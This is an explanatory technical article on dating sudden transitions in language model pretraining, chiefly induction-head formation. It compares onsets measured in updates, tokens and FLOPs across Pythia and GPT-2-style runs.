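# Tokens, updates or FLOPs: how to locate sudden transitions in language model pretraining

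## How training is counted, and what a sudden transition is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of its training. In this stage, an algorithm called the optimizer uses a very large body of text to adjust the network's numerical weights so that the true next token becomes more probable. Most of a model's abilities build up gradually during pretraining, but a few appear abruptly. In these cases, a measured score stays near its starting level for a while, climbs steeply and then flattens out. Researchers call such an event a phase change, a phase transition or simply a transition. Its onset point is the place in training where the climb begins.

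Researchers can report the onset of a transition in optimizer updates, tokens processed, arithmetic operations performed, or training loss. Two runs that match on one of these measures may differ widely on another. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) collects earlier reports on the best-studied transition, the formation of induction heads, which place it between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. Part of that range may come from the choice of unit.

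### One update

Training software cuts the text into sequences of equal length. The context size, C, is the number of tokens in one sequence, and the batch size, B, is the number of sequences that go through the model together. At every position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in nats. The loss is 10.8 nats when the model spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and 0.69 nats when it gives the correct token a probability of one half.

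The optimizer uses the average loss over the batch to compute which direction to move each weight, then changes all the weights at once. This change is called an update, or training step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. It usually rises from near zero during a warm-up and falls later. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 3,000 updates of warm-up followed by a slow decay to zero.

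An update therefore seems a poor standard measure, since it may use a few hundred tokens or a few million. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) lists 2 million tokens per update for the Pythia model family and 0.5 million for a set of GPT-2 replications, so 1,000 updates in Pythia use as many tokens as 4,000 in the replications.

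### From updates to tokens to FLOPs

With U for the number of updates, the token count N follows by definition:

N = U × B × C

For example, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on the same data in the same order. At every model size, each update used a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total.

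Token counts are worth recomputing, even though the multiplication is simple. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) gives 8.4 million tokens for update 8 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 67 million for update 64. Multiplying the number of updates by the published batch and context sizes gives 16.8 million and 134 million, twice as many.

Training FLOPs are the floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, that a run has spent so far. The usual estimate is

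FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × N

Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting the operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the directions for the update, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. In their paper, N stands for parameters, C for compute, and B for a batch size in tokens.

Here are the smallest Pythia model and the 6.9-billion-parameter one in all three units.

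| Update | Tokens | FLOPs, 70M model | FLOPs, 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,097,152 | 2.38 × 10¹⁴ | 8.11 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 2,097,152,000 | 2.38 × 10¹⁷ | 8.11 × 10¹⁹ |
| 143,000 (end) | 299,892,736,000 | 3.40 × 10¹⁹ | 1.16 × 10²² |

At update 1,000, the two models have trained on the same number of tokens, but the larger one has used 341 times as many FLOPs. It passes the smaller model's 1,000-update FLOP total during its third update, and by update 1,000 it has used more than twice the FLOPs of the smaller model's whole run.

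The factor of 341 depends on which parameters are counted. The table follows Kaplan and colleagues and leaves out the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. Without them, the "70M" model has 18,915,328 parameters and the "6.9B" model has 6,444,163,072. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Chinchilla, a later and equally influential scaling study, counted all parameters. Including embeddings hardly changes the count for the 6.9B model, but they make up nearly three quarters of the 70M model's weights, so using total parameters lowers the factor from 341 to about 99.

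The rule also omits the part of the attention computation that grows with context size because each token is compared with the tokens before it. This part is about C / (12 × width) of the computation that the rule counts, where C is the context size and width is the length of the vector that represents each token. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models were mostly far wider than a twelfth of the context. The omission is 4% for the 6.9B Pythia model, which has a width of 4,096, but a third for the 70M model, which has a width of 512. With this part and the output layer included, training the 6.9B model takes roughly 140 times as much computation as training the 70M model. The difference is about two orders of magnitude on any of these counts, but anyone comparing FLOPs across models that include very small ones needs to state which parameter count they used.

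Training loss has no such conversion formula, so one has to read it from the run's log. It measures what the run has achieved so far, while the other units measure what the run has used.

### Induction heads and the shape of a transition

Language models of this kind are transformers, built from layers that contain attention heads. An attention head lets the computation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions, each with its own weight. The head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A B occurred earlier in the text and the current token is A, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

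If each word in "Mr Okafor thanked the driver and Mr" is one token, an induction head at the second "Mr" (position 7) puts most of its attention weight on position 2, the token that followed the first "Mr". This makes "Okafor" a likely continuation, even if the name never occurs in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized word statistics can't help.

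One attention layer normally cannot do this. The weight that a head gives to an earlier position depends on the contents of the two positions involved, and position 2 initially holds only "Okafor", with no trace of the word before it. Two heads in successive layers solve the problem:

1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copies information about "Mr" from position 1 into position 2.
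2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches from position 7 for a position that carries the mark "preceded by Mr". It finds position 2 and copies "Okafor" from there.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to solve this task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) restates this result as a requirement that the size of a one-layer model grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, extend the two-layer result by showing that two layers are also enough for patterns in which the match covers several preceding tokens.

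Changing the architecture can remove the obstacle. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a token's key, the vector that later positions search against, with the key of the token before it. This gives the head the missing information about the preceding token. One-layer models with this "smeared key" acquired the ability to use earlier text, and deeper models acquired it sooner than usual.

The formation of induction heads is easy to see on a training curve. Olsson and colleagues gauged how much a model gains from context by measuring how much lower its loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the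 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there, the only exception to its ever slower decline. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Induction heads have since become the standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses them as a case study in three chapters. Other components can follow a similar curve much later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracks retrieval heads, which fetch facts from earlier in a long text, through 45 saved copies of the model OLMo-2. Their number stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. The paper also gives the onset in updates, at 480,000, which works out to about 4.2 million tokens per update. It does not claim a formal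 phase transition, because the evidence is a single run whose learning-rate schedule or data mixture might have caused the jump.

### Onset spread

The onset spread measures how closely onset points agree in a given unit across runs that differ in one named setting, such as batch size. It is the largest onset value in that unit divided by the smallest, so a spread of 1 means all the onsets are equal. A unit is stable under a setting if the spread stays small while the setting changes a lot. Because the ratio uses only the two extreme runs, a single badly measured onset can inflate it.

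Two invented runs of the same model show how much the unit matters. They differ only in batch size, by a factor of 8.

| | Batch size | Context size | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 131 million |
| Run 2 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,900 | 996 million |
| Onset spread | | | 1.05 | 7.6 |

The two transitions occur at nearly the same update, but one comes almost eight times later than the other when measured in tokens. The ratio is the same in FLOPs because both runs use the same model. If the second run had begun its climb at update 250, the token counts would match exactly and the update counts would differ by a factor of 8.

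Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose the larger batch is r times the smaller one and its onset comes s times earlier in updates, with s between 1 and r. The spread is then s in updates and r / s in tokens, and the product of the two is always r. For r = 8, an onset near update 707 gives a spread of 2.8 in both units, so the onset is not stable in either.

When batch size and context size are equal in all runs, tokens are updates times a constant, so the two units have identical spreads. This is true of the Pythia models, so comparing them can distinguish tokens from FLOPs but not tokens from updates. Distinguishing tokens from updates requires runs that differ in batch size or context size.

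### What a stable unit is good for

Anyone who compares two runs, for example to find out whether new training data makes an ability appear earlier, needs to know that a difference in onset is not merely due to a different batch size. A stable unit would also make it possible to forecast the onset before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues see uses for such forecasts in choosing data and making training more efficient. Olsson and colleagues are concerned with safety, because if useful abilities can form abruptly, so can undesired or dangerous behaviour. They see the induction-head transition as an example of abrupt change that researchers can study closely.

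The most immediate use is in deciding when to save checkpoints, the copies of the weights that researchers study later. If a transition ends before the first checkpoint, its onset can't be measured. Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints to study induction heads. They did not use OLMo because its first checkpoint, which they place at 4 billion tokens, was probably too late. For the three models that Xu compares, the earliest published checkpoints are at about 2 million tokens (Pythia 1B), 2 billion (OLMo 1B) and 20 billion (OLMoE). Xu dates induction in OLMoE to 20 billion tokens, but that is the model's first checkpoint, so the figure is an upper limit and the true onset may be much earlier.

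Even Pythia has gaps between its checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues saved the weights at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth update. If a transition begins between updates 1,000 and 2,000, the saved weights alone locate it only to within a factor of two, a range of about 2.1 billion tokens.

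## Fixing the onset point before comparing units

Two papers can study the same training run and report different onset points without either being wrong. They may have measured different things, picked different points on the curve, or used checkpoints from different moments. Any of these can move the onset as much as a change of unit does, so a fair comparison of units has to use the same measurement, point on the curve, and checkpoints.

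### Four metrics for copying

Researchers usually test for induction heads with a sequence of n random tokens that appears twice in a row. Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50, or half the context size if the context is shorter than 100 tokens, and compute four metrics on this input.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. For a head h it is

PS(h) = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

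where α(i, j) is the attention weight that the head gives to position j from position i. With n = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the formula takes the weight on position 2, the token that came next the first time. A perfect induction head scores 1. Aoyama and colleagues track the best head in each model.

A high score can also arise by chance when the context is very short, because the head has few positions to attend to. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from chance at a context size of 4, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a related metric for a labelling task. It subtracts the attention on the incorrect label from the attention on the correct one, so attention that falls equally on both cancels out.

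Logit attribution measures what a head does to the prediction. A logit is the raw score that the model computes for a token before it turns all the scores into probabilities. The head's direct contribution to the logits is

c = x W_O W_U

where x is the head's output, W_O is the output matrix of the attention block and W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores. Aoyama and colleagues center these contributions, keep the positive ones, and compare the contribution to the correct token with the contributions to the other tokens in the test sequence. The formula leaves out any effect that the head has by way of later layers.

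In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right position but make the model less likely to predict the token there. Judged by their prefix-matching score alone, these heads would count as induction heads.

The remaining two metrics test the whole model. Both measure associative recall, the ability to produce B after A B … A:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[top prediction at i = xᵢ]

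mean rank = (1/n) × Σ rank of xᵢ among all predictions at i

Both sums again run over the second copy. The bracket is 1 if the model's most probable token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. The most probable token has rank 1, so a falling mean rank is an improvement.

Accuracy moves last because it rises only when the correct token reaches rank 1. If the correct token climbs from rank 50,257, the bottom of the GPT-2 vocabulary, to rank 2, the mean rank improves greatly but accuracy stays at zero. Aoyama and colleagues plot one example, a 125-million-parameter model, in which all four metrics change abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind.

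The delay can hide a transition altogether. In the run with a batch size of 512, the model appears never to have learned the task, judging by accuracy, yet the mean rank of the correct token drops abruptly. That run lasted one billion tokens, which is only about 1,900 updates at a context size of 1,024, so it may have ended before the correct token ranked first.

The delay also varies with batch and context size, so it can't be removed by subtracting a constant. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate onset formula for each metric across 35 models. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 128, the formulas give an onset near update 9,000 by mean rank, 10,400 by prefix matching, 12,200 by logit attribution and 48,000 by accuracy. For the batch and context sizes of the Pythia models, they give an onset by accuracy only about 10% later than by prefix matching. These are fitted values, and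 the plotted run at batch size 16 and context size 128 shows a smaller delay than the formulas do. Still, a comparison should not mix onsets measured by accuracy with onsets measured by prefix matching.

### Update 4,000 or update 38,000

A much larger gap appears in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which studies the training of a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters. The paper uses the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which becomes more negative as the model gains more from context. The score settled at −0.5 nats after about 4,000 updates.

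They also ran a harder copying test. Each input strings together 50 random sequences of about 18 tokens, then repeats the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model has to produce the remaining six. It developed this ability only after around 38,000 updates, 9.5 times the earlier figure. Batch size and context size are constant within a run, so the ratio is also 9.5 in tokens and in FLOPs.

The exact ratio should be treated with some caution because the paper's update and token counts do not match. Eight processors, each handling 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, process 524,288 tokens per update. At that rate, 38,000 updates are 19.9 billion tokens, but the paper also places the surge in copying at 15 billion tokens, or about update 28,600. Accuracy was low until 10 billion tokens, or about update 19,000. Even this earliest figure is almost five times 4,000, the update at which the change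 in the in-context learning score ends, and that change must have begun earlier.

The two metrics probably differ so much because they require different amounts of skill. In ordinary text, even a weak tendency to repeat a name or phrase lowers the loss. In the copying test, the model must find the right passage among 50, up to about 900 tokens back, and then produce six tokens without an error. Lv and colleagues conclude that copying on the training text had already saturated by the time the test accuracy rose. The onset of copying therefore depends on the metric, even within one model.

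### Can the metric create the jump?

The underlying ability may also have grown smoothly, with only the scoring of the six-token test making it look sudden. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all six are correct with probability p⁶. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises slowly at first and then quickly, from 2% to 12% to 53%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. It attributes the sharpness to the researcher's choice of metric. In its addition example, as Quanta Magazine describes it, larger models got more and more of the digits right, so improvement looked gradual once the score gave credit for partly correct answers.

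*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. Let Z be a continuous score and τ the level that counts as success. A pass-or-fail benchmark reports

A = P(Z > τ)

If Z varies little across questions, A jumps from near 0 to near 1 as Z passes τ, even if Z changes slowly.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the claim that jumps disappear under smoother metrics. It scores intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. It plots accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. All three begin to improve only after the pretraining loss has fallen below a certain level, so the turning point remains under both continuous metrics.

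Comparisons of many finished models provide some evidence against sudden transitions. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and Wang examined two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. But if each kind of model improves abruptly at a different size, pooling them would also produce a smooth curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these transitions as contested.

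The objection is weaker for induction heads than for most benchmarks. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and loss is the kind of smooth measure the critics recommend. The score still changes abruptly, and the overall training loss has a bump at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites the critique as a reason to rely on continuous measurements inside the model.

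Even a continuous internal metric can exaggerate a jump. An attention weight is the exponential of a position's raw attention score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. If 99 out of 100 positions have raw scores of zero, the remaining position gets 7% of the attention with a raw score of 2, half with 4.6 and 92% with 7. The prefix-matching score can therefore climb steeply while the raw score rises at a constant rate. For this reason, the loss-based evidence is a more convincing sign of a real transition, although the prefix-matching score is better for finding when the heads form.

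### Picking a point on the curve

Once the metric is fixed, researchers have to decide which point on its curve is the onset. Aoyama and colleagues list two rules from earlier work. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) took the first point at which the metric exceeds a threshold, and Chen and colleagues (2024) took the steepest point on the curve. Aoyama and colleagues instead fit three connected straight lines to the curve, for the initial flat part, the climb and the final plateau. They define the onset as the first knot, where the initial flat line meets the climbing one.

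Here is an invented prefix-matching curve with a checkpoint every 200 updates.

| Update | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The rules date the same transition as follows.

| Rule | Onset (update) |
|---|---|
| First knot of the three-line fit | 689 |
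| First checkpoint above 0.1 | 800 |
| Steepest slope | 1,000 |
| First checkpoint above 0.5 | 1,200 |

In the best fit, the first line rises by 0.013 per checkpoint and the second by 0.22, and they cross at update 689. The score rises fastest on either side of update 1,000, in the middle of the climb. The latest onset estimate is 1.7 times the earliest, even though the model, metric and data are the same.

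Using one rule throughout removes much of this problem. If a second run has the same curve stretched to twice the length, every rule places the onset twice as late (given checkpoints stretched to match), so the onset spread is always 2. The choice of rule matters when the curves differ in shape. A run with the same first knot but half the slope would reach a score of 0.5 about 400 updates later than the run above, so a threshold of 0.5 would record a later onset even though the climb began at the same update.

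The slope of the climb can differ between runs. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training sequences that contain a repeated pair of tokens while keeping batch size and context size fixed. More repetition made the climb steeper but had no statistically significant effect on the first knot. The final height also varies, because models trained with larger batches ended up with weaker induction heads, and a fixed threshold could miss a weak head.

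The three-line fit handles such differences better, so it is the best of these rules for comparing units. But it assumes that the curve has three roughly straight parts, and it needs enough checkpoints before the climb to fit the first line. The choice of time axis also matters, because a curve that looks straight against updates bends when plotted against their logarithm.

### One transition in two stages

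All of these rules treat the transition as one event, but an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and found that the two kinds of head develop at different times.

They divided the run into stages using the local learning coefficient, λ, which requires no prior knowledge of the heads. Around a local minimum of the loss, there is a region of weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions, λ is d/2. It is lower if the weights can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

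Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at successive checkpoints, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where λ briefly stops changing with the logarithm of training time. These plateaus are the boundaries between stages. Other measurements then showed what the model had learned in each stage.

| Updates | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
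| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads; in-context learning score drops |

They found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. The transition starts around update 6,500 if measured by the previous-token heads, and around update 8,500, about 1.3 times as late, if measured by the prefix-matching score or the in-context learning score. The heads that later form the circuit begin to read and write shared information before update 6,500, when neither the attention patterns nor the outputs show a measurable change.

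Training runs with other random seeds gave similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues present the results as case studies and do not claim that models with other architectures or datasets develop in the same way. Still, the finding shows that the onset of "the induction circuit" is ambiguous unless one names the component. A setting such as batch size could in principle delay one kind of head more than the other, and measuring only the induction head would miss the difference.

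### Checkpoint spacing as an error bar

A saved checkpoint shows only whether the onset has happened yet. In the invented curve above, the fit puts the onset at update 689, but the measured scores show only that the steep climb starts between updates 600 and 800. The fit's extra precision comes from assuming straight lines.

Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per run, at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to one billion. The gaps are proportionally widest where the token count doubles, such as from 100 to 200 million. With a batch size of 128 and a context size of 1,024, the mean onset falls in that gap, near update 970 (127 million tokens), and the neighbouring checkpoints are at about updates 763 and 1,526. The onsets from three random seeds had a standard deviation of only about 5%,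 but all three runs used the same checkpoint grid, so the grid could still cause a larger error in each of them.

Olsson and colleagues could locate the transition more precisely in small models than in large ones. They saved the small models every 50 updates, or about 52 million tokens, and placed the transition at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. They saved the larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, only each time the number of updates doubled. If the updates were the same size as in the small models, these checkpoints would fall at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one would be within the paper's general range for the transition, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues warn that a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence when a run has only about 15 checkpoints.

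For the Pythia models, the widest gap between checkpoints is from update 1,000 to update 2,000, since later gaps cover the same number of tokens but are proportionally smaller. OLMo's first checkpoint is at about 4 billion tokens, so it gives only an upper limit for any onset before that point.

Because each onset is known only to within an interval, so is the onset spread. If one onset lies between a and b and a later one between c and d, the true spread can be as large as d / a and as small as c / b, or 1 if the intervals touch or overlap. For example, if one Pythia model has its onset between updates 512 and 1,000 and another between 1,000 and 2,000, their spread could be anything from 1 to 3.9. If one reported only the first checkpoint after each onset, onsets at updates 990 and 1,010 would appear to differ by a factor of two, while onsets at 1,010 and 1,990 would appear identical.

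## Comparing models of different size at one batch size

The simplest way to compare units is to train models of different sizes with the same batch size and context size, then see where the transition begins in each. The usual reference is a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. Many were small models of one to six layers, including the smeared-key models and their controls. The others were a series of six "full-scale" models with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

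Every model had a context size of 8,192 tokens. In the checkpoint schedule of the full-scale models, update 2,048 falls at 2.15 billion tokens, so the batch size was 1,048,576 tokens, or 128 sequences.

### The token window

The use of context improved abruptly in every model with more than one layer. Olsson and colleagues place the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about updates 2,400 to 4,800. The in-context learning score settled at about −0.4 nats in both the two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens of a text, so subtracting the loss at the 50th token removes most of that lead. Because the score settles at about the same value in every model, a fixed threshold on it does not favour large or small models.

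Aoyama and colleagues later cited the window as 1 to 3 billion tokens, which is the 2022 paper's range for its small models alone. The paper's range for models in general, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is the better one to use across sizes.

The checkpoints of the full-scale models are too sparse to show whether the transition comes somewhat later in larger models, as the two ranges might suggest. No checkpoint falls between 2.15 and about 4.3 billion tokens, so a transition that began at 2.2 billion tokens could look much the same as one that began at 4.2 billion.

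The agreement across sizes could also come from something the runs shared. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and the learning rate of the small models warmed up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. An unusual stretch of data or the end of the warm-up might have triggered the transition at the same point in training in every model.

Two experiments make this less likely. Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models only on books, and the transition developed the same way. They also trained the smeared-key models exactly like the small ones, and the transition came earlier in the two-layer version than in its control, so the shared schedule alone did not fix the timing. Both experiments used small models, so they are weaker evidence about the models with billions of parameters.

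### Tokens and updates give the same answer

These runs all use the same batch size and context size, so the onset spread is the same in tokens, in updates, and in any other unit that multiplies U by some power of the batch size and some power of the context size. Agreement in tokens across runs of this kind is therefore not evidence that tokens are a better unit than the others.

The two largest models, with 24 and 40 layers, are a partial exception. Olsson and colleagues increased their number of tokens per update after update 2,048, shortly before the window opens. From then on, these two models had seen more tokens than the smaller ones at the same update, so their onsets could in principle show whether tokens or updates better locate the start of the climb. But the next checkpoint is at update 4,096, and the whole climb might fall between these two checkpoints.

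### Why FLOPs fail

FLOPs depend on model size as well as on tokens, so these runs can test them. With P for the number of parameters, the FLOPs spent by the onset are about 6 × P × N. For a small and a large model,

FLOP ratio = (P_large / P_small) × (N_large / N_small)

If the transition begins at the same token count in both models, a model 100 times larger will have used about 100 times as many FLOPs by then. The FLOPs would match only if the larger model began its transition after a hundredth of the tokens.

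The full-scale models differ in size by a factor of 1,000. If all their onsets lie between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the onsets of the largest and smallest models differ by at most a factor of 2 in tokens, but by a factor of 500 to 2,000 in FLOPs.

The mismatch is clearer in updates. A 13-million-parameter model that begins its transition at 2.5 billion tokens has trained for about 2,400 updates. The 13-billion-parameter model uses the same number of FLOPs in 2.4 updates. If FLOPs determined when the transition begins, the larger model's induction heads would start forming during the third update, when it has trained on only about 3 million tokens and its learning rate has barely started to rise.

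Counting more of the arithmetic reduces the factor of 1,000, but the factor remains too large for FLOPs to be a useful measure here. Including the output layer lowers it to about 280, and also including attention over all 8,192 tokens lowers it to about 230. The true figure is between these two because some heads in these models attend only to nearby tokens.

### A regression over 35 models

Aoyama and colleagues estimated the effect of model size directly. They fitted the equation

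log U = α + β log B + γ log C + θ log M

where U is the onset in updates and M is the number of parameters. The coefficient θ shows how the onset depends on size once the equation has accounted for batch size and context size. A model k times larger has its onset at k^θ times as many updates, so θ = 0 means that size has no effect.

With prefix matching as the metric, the estimate is θ = −0.003, with a standard error of 0.063. Taken at face value, this means that a model 100 times larger begins its transition about 1% earlier. The 95% confidence interval includes moderate effects in either direction, although the abstract calls the onset "agnostic to model size". The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in size for all four metrics, calculated from the published coefficients.

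| Metric | θ | 95% interval for θ | Onset in a model 100 times larger, as a multiple | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.003 | −0.130 to 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.55 to 1.8 |
| Logit attribution | −0.007 | −0.137 to 0.123 | 0.97 | 0.53 to 1.8 |
| Recall accuracy | −0.015 | −0.188 to 0.157 | 0.93 | 0.42 to 2.1 |
| Mean rank | 0.130 | −0.068 to 0.327 | 1.8 | 0.73 to 4.5 |

For prefix matching, the data are compatible with an onset up to 1.8 times earlier or later over a hundredfold range of model size. For mean rank, the best estimate is that the onset comes 1.8 times later in the larger model, and the interval includes a factor of 4. None of the four coefficients differs significantly from zero.

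The same estimates rule out onset at a constant number of FLOPs. At a fixed batch and context size, this would require the number of updates at onset to be inversely proportional to model size (θ = −1). The prefix-matching estimate is about 16 standard errors from −1, and the mean-rank estimate is almost 12.

Cross-validation also gives no reason to include model size. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 28 models at a time and predicted the onsets of the other seven. Averaged over the five rounds, the prefix-matching equation explained 85% of the variance in the held-out onsets, with or without the size term. For mean rank, the average was 78% without the size term and 76% with it.

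Of the 35 models, 29 are GPT-2-style models in only three sizes, with 15 at 50 million parameters, seven at 125 million and seven at 350 million. The other six are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest model is 138 times the size of the smallest, which is just over two orders of magnitude, not more than three as the paper states.

Every model with a billion parameters or more is a Pythia model, and all six Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. The GPT-2-style models all used much smaller updates; the largest in their batch-size experiment was 524,288 tokens, a quarter of Pythia's. The largest models therefore also had the largest updates, and they were trained on different text. The regression can separate the effect of model size from that of batch size only if the straight-line relation among the small GPT-2-style models continues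 up to Pythia's batch size.

Two comparisons within the set do not depend on that assumption. One is among the six Pythia models, which cover a hundredfold range of sizes at a single setting. The other is among the GPT-2-style models, which cover only a sevenfold range of sizes but vary in batch and context size and share a peak learning rate of 0.0005. The GPT-2-style models also differ in depth as size changes, from 2 to 12 to 24 layers.

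The confidence interval is probably also too narrow. It assumes that the 35 onsets are independent measurements, but the Pythia models share a data order and a checkpoint schedule. The early checkpoints are so far apart that onsets differing by almost a factor of two could appear to be the same.

### Other circuits in the Pythia models

Abilities other than copying can also be compared across sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks throughout training. In one task, indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

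In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to "the year 17" and has to complete the second year. The score is the probability it gives to endings from 33 to 99 minus its probability for endings from 00 to 32. The other two tasks test whether the model matches a pronoun to a name and a verb to its subject. All four scores are continuous, which weakens the objection that a pass-or-fail metric creates the jump.

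All models with more than 70 million parameters learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, measured in tokens. The same was true of the greater-than task for all models with more than 160 million.

For the models up to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues also looked for the parts responsible. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would change the score. They then kept the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They scored every attention head in the circuit for several known roles and added up the scores for each role.

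In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which find the correct name in the drink sentence and copy it, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in the model's score on that task.

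Even this wider window, from 2 to 8 billion tokens, is narrow compared with the differences in FLOPs. The largest of these models has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. If its name-mover heads formed at 2 billion tokens and the smallest model's formed at 8 billion, the largest model would still have used about ten times as many FLOPs to form them. The gap would be larger if the heads formed at any other points in the window.

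These onset points are approximate. At 2.1 million tokens per update, 2 billion tokens is about update 950, where Pythia's checkpoints are far apart. The formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of the climb near update 400, or 0.8 billion tokens, for Pythia's batch and context size. Part of the difference may be that the formula locates the first bend in the curve rather than the point at which the heads are plainly visible.

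Using circuits to date the emergence of heads can also mislead, because, as Tigges and colleagues note, a circuit found at a checkpoint where the model performs poorly is generally not meaningful. A head that already performs its function might therefore be missing from the total until the model gets better at the task, which could make heads and abilities appear to emerge closer together than they do. This problem does not affect the comparison of task scores across sizes, which needs no circuit.

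### Cases where token counts disagree

One exception in the Pythia results is indirect object identification, which the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The 6.9-billion and 12-billion models had learning curves more like that of the 160-million model. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar pattern on SciQ, a harder set of science questions. The limit on learning speed surprised them because earlier work had found the opposite trend on some tasks.

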